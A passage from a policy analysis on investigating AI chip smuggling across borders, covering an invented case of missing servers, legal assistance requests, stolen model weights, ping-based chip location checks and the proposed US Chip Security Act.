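In the invented case, the meter reading is weaker evidence than it seems, because an idle server might still draw about 2.5 kilowatts, and 120 idle servers would then also draw 0.3 megawatts. Idle chips are common. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that the security firm Lava found more than 12,000 Nvidia chips through monitoring pages that their owners had left open to the internet, and that nearly 60 per cent of the chips were idle at the time. The officers' count is therefore the main evidence, and the reading only supports it.

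A's request could present the facts like this:

| Fact | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer shipped 120 servers to B | Invoice, air waybills and serial numbers, all attached | High |
| All 120 reached the data centre | A delivery note signed by the company | Medium, because no other record confirms it |
| The officers found 30 there in June | Two officers counted them and read the serial numbers from the running machines | High |
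| The company's racks were drawing 0.3 megawatts | One reading of one meter | Medium |
| The other 90 have left B | Inferred from the count | Low |
| The 90 are in China | A tip from a source A cannot name | Low, and for use only as a lead |

"High" here means that A can supply a document or a witness, "medium" that A has one source and nothing to check it against, and "low" that A has only an inference or an untested tip. Rating weak evidence as low helps protect A's credibility, although some investigators may worry that it gives B an excuse to do nothing. B's police will discover the weak points anyway, and if A has overstated one fact, they may doubt the rest.

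Lava's researchers found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips at internet addresses that appeared to be in China. They warned that the owner might have routed traffic through China from somewhere else, and that the finding did not establish an export violation.

### Questions for the people with the records

A would ask B's customs service for every import entry in the company's name since January, and every export or transit declaration by the company or its freight agent. Ninety of these servers weigh about 12 tonnes without packaging, so officials could also look for outgoing electronics of roughly that weight, in one consignment or several. They shouldn't search by weight alone, because C4ADS, an American non-profit that studies trade records, found valuable chip shipments recorded without weight, freight or insurance figures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth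 of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

The landlord should have the lease, which gives the number of racks and the power the company rented. If the lease provides only 0.4 megawatts, the site could not have run all 120 servers at full load. A would also ask for the loading bay's delivery and removal logs, the visitor list and any camera footage. The landlord isn't a suspect and has a reason to help. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* explains that hosting AI chips can create export control risks for a data centre's operator too. B's police should visit the landlord first because new footage may soon overwrite the old.

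A needs the power company's hourly readings since January. If the load was 1.2 megawatts in April and fell to 0.3 over one weekend in May, somebody switched off or removed the servers that weekend, and customs officers would have a date to check. If the load never rose above 0.3, the missing 90 were probably never installed. The power company may meter only the whole building, in which case B would also need the landlord's readings for each tenant.

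B's police will also want to know exactly what the buyer signed, who paid the manufacturer, and from which bank. They will ask whether any of the 90 servers has contacted the manufacturer for a software update or a repair since June, and from which internet address. They will also ask whether the manufacturer or A's officials already had doubts about this buyer, and whether B may use the answers in its own courts. A should attach as many of the answers as it can to the request. Otherwise B will have to write back for them, and it may wait as long as Singapore has for Super Micro's records.

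### Innocent explanations

The company may have a good explanation. The request should list the likely ones, both to be fair to the company and because B can check each one.

| Explanation | Record that would test it |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer had delivered only part of the order | Air waybills, import entries and the manufacturer's invoices |
| The 90 are in a warehouse, waiting for power or cooling | Warehouse receipts, then a visit |
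| The company moved them to another site in B | A second lease, haulage invoices and power readings there |
| They went back for testing or repair | The manufacturer's return authorisation and an export declaration |
| The officers saw only one of the company's rooms | The floor plan attached to the lease, then a second visit |
| The company sold them to another firm in B | The sales invoice and the buyer's inventory |

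Chips could plausibly cross a border for testing, because they may go through several rounds of it before reaching a customer. But the manufacturer would know about most returns, so this explanation is easy to check. A local sale would mean the servers had not left B, though it could still make the end-user statement false.

If the company produces a warehouse receipt, officers still need to visit the warehouse and switch on a random sample of the servers, in case they are replicas like those alleged in the Super Micro case. If B finds no support for any of the explanations, A has a much stronger case for a search warrant.

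### Changing the form for stolen weights

After a theft of model weights, the requesting state should send two requests. The first only asks a hosting company to preserve its data. It should include the company's name, the internet address or account, the exact times with their time zone, a short description of the offence and a statement that a formal request will follow. The state should not delay this request to finish a longer document.

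The second asks the company to disclose the data. UNODC's *Mutual Legal Assistance Request Checklist*, which covers electronic evidence, begins with whether investigators could get the material directly from the service provider or through the police. If they need a formal request, it should separate the customer's name, payments and connection times from the stored file, because many countries require stronger grounds for disclosing stored content.

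The field for goods has to identify the model without revealing anything useful to a competitor. It could give the file's size and date, the number of separate files that make up the model and a hash of each, which can't be used to rebuild the model. If the thief changed some of the files, the hashes of the others will still match. The request should also state that the owner has never published the weights and briefly describe how it protected them, but it doesn't need to describe the model's design or training data.

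If none of the hashes match, an expert will have to compare the suspect model with the original, and some tests need both sets of weights. The owner will not want to send its weights abroad. The requested state could instead send a copy of the suspect file, or let an expert whom both sides accept compare the two models on a computer with no network connection.

Weights cases also need different limits on use. In a chip case, the requesting state promises not to misuse the records it receives. In a weights case, the owner needs promises from the requested state's police, who may end up with a working copy of a very valuable model. The police should agree to keep the copy offline, run it only for an agreed test, and return or destroy it after the trial. A government that wants its own AI industry to catch up may find these promises hard to keep, and the owner could not easily tell if the government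 broke them.

### Checking where a chip is

Chips could provide better evidence by reporting roughly where they are. In a ping check, a server at a known location sends a signal, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives two milliseconds after the server sends the signal, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence because the network may be busy. The check does not expose the data on the chip, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

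*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates that a location verification system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It recommends ping checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads. Feldgoise said in an interview in Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that he and his colleagues had simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them.

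CSET puts the accuracy of locating a chip by ping at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not two data centres in the same city. A ping also can't show who is using a chip, and a well-resourced smuggler might be able to fake the reply. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* says that pings provide little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

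In the invented case, a ping check would have shown that 720 chips were not responding. That would have been only a lead, because chips would not respond whether their servers were boxed in a warehouse in B or disconnected by smugglers in China. But investigators would have had that lead earlier, perhaps in April instead of June.

Nvidia's position on tracking has changed quickly. In March 2026 its trade association called the tracking requirements in a proposed American law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the law, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could do it. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use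 its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. According to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), the software is free and already covers more than 100,000 chips.

Nvidia has not given a start date for the software. It relies on signed reports that are said to work only on the company's two newest generations of chips, which would exclude the H100s in several smuggling cases. Nvidia says the data will support BIS audits, and has not announced any plan to share the data with other governments. Police in Malaysia would still have to request it from Washington or the cloud company.

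### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, an American bill, would require such checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga and seven colleagues introduced a House version on 15 May, according to U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December 2026, the last senior lawmaker whose approval the bill needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades, so the Act will probably become law, but it had not as of early December.

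Lawmakers had not yet released the final text, which reportedly changed little in the last negotiations. Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, contains a detailed version from June. That version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. The mechanism could be a ping check, a regular audit of the site or a signed statement from a trusted company. The department may waive the requirement, and the text does not direct it to demand a "kill switch" that would disable chips remotely.

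The June text would also let the department record each chip's location and user, and make companies supply the information. In the invented case, officials could look up the 90 serial numbers in this register to see whether anyone had reported moving or selling the servers. CNAS, another think tank, had already proposed a duty to notify BIS of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership in a June 2025 report (CNAS (2025)). But the June text's register is optional, and section 1761(h), the secrecy rule for licence files, would apply to it. The text sets out no procedure for sharing the record with a foreign government.

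The proposed duty to report diversion has weakened. Cotton's original bill required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The version a House committee approved in March 2026 still required reports when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination. Under the June text, the rules "may include" such a duty but would not have to.

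The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version would cost BIS $12 million between 2026 and 2031, mostly for ten extra staff. It expects that supplying the required information would cost companies less than $214 million a year in total. That figure is only the legal threshold for an expensive mandate, and the estimate excludes the cost of adding tracking to chips that need an export licence, so it is a poor measure of the Act's full cost to industry.

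Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which a company could prepare for, and that a year is too long to wait. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the first objection is clearly right, because an unannounced inspection would have been much harder to stage than the one in the Super Micro case. The Commerce Department could solve this by requiring random visits in its rules.

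### Rewards and treaty inspections

A reward might persuade someone who packed, drove or signed for the 90 missing servers to talk. In 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed a programme in which BIS would pay informants a share of the fines that resulted from their tips. Because rewards would come only from fines, the programme would cost taxpayers little, but it might not attract a warehouse worker who doubts that an American court will ever collect from a trader in Asia. A defence lawyer would also point out that a paid witness gains from a conviction. Rewards are therefore most useful for leads to documents, which a court can judge without relying on the informant.

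An AI treaty could go further and give inspectors the right to enter data centres without asking for consent each time. Rehman wants a compulsory register partly because it could help inspectors verify a future treaty. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that checks built into chips could make countries more confident that others were complying, and so more willing to cooperate. It also lists unsolved problems, including how to stop a government from tampering with chips in its own territory.

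No reliable estimate of the cost of treaty inspections seems to exist, and no such treaty is in force. If China joined one, inspectors could look for the servers at the end of the route, which no other proposal allows. But China would probably not accept inspections meant to enforce American export controls. It might accept a treaty that limited every member's AI development equally, but inspectors under that treaty would have no reason to ask whether a chip had an American licence.

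### Objections to sharing more

Companies have good reason to worry about commercial secrecy, because a list of every chip's serial number, location and user would show competitors how much computing power each company has. Hackers would want the list too. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) warns in its subtitle that the Chip Security Act means "building an attack surface". The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* defends the Act on the grounds that it prohibits backdoors, kill switches and spyware, but hackers could still steal the list despite those prohibitions.

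CSET suggests that a certified third party run the servers for ping checks. That seems better than having companies hold the location data and report only suspected diversion, because investigators would then depend on the companies, and employees of some suppliers have allegedly falsified checks. With a third party, a foreign police force could submit 90 serial numbers and learn where each chip last responded from, without seeing the locations of anyone else's chips. The request form already limits disclosure in the same way, by naming particular machines and dates. In Singapore, judges also hear applications for production orders in private.

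A government could also use a smuggling allegation to hurt a rival country's companies or to learn about their business. Singapore's Act gives some protection against this, because the Attorney-General must refuse a request if there are substantial grounds for believing that its purpose is to prejudice somebody because of nationality or political opinions. Many people in the chip cases are Chinese, so a request whose main ground for suspicion is a director's nationality should be refused. The column for the basis of each fact makes such a request easier to notice, since "the director is Chinese" would be a very weak entry there.

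Requested states may also complain that they give more than they get. Singapore requires a promise from countries without a treaty, but it covers only future requests, which is little help to police who need a supplier's records now. The requesting state could make a better offer by attaching the records it already has, listing what it will supply next and when, and promising to report the outcome. If it can't share something because of grand jury secrecy or to protect a source, it should say so at the start. Singapore might have handled Super Micro's records differently if American officials had told it in July 2025 what they could not provide.

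The hardest objection to meet is that a country should not have to enforce another country's policy. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, points out in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia import a great many AI chips for the size of their economies. Their governments have an interest in keeping data centre customers, including Chinese ones. A well-written request can avoid the question of American policy by asking B to investigate, under B's law, a lie told in B. This doesn't work if nobody lied and B's law allowed the shipment.

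In that case, A should ask only for help that doesn't depend on a local crime, such as customs records that B is willing to share, or a second visit with the company's consent. If B refuses even that, A should ask for a written reason. A can then tell whether B needs more information, such as serial numbers that A can email, or does not enforce A's export controls.
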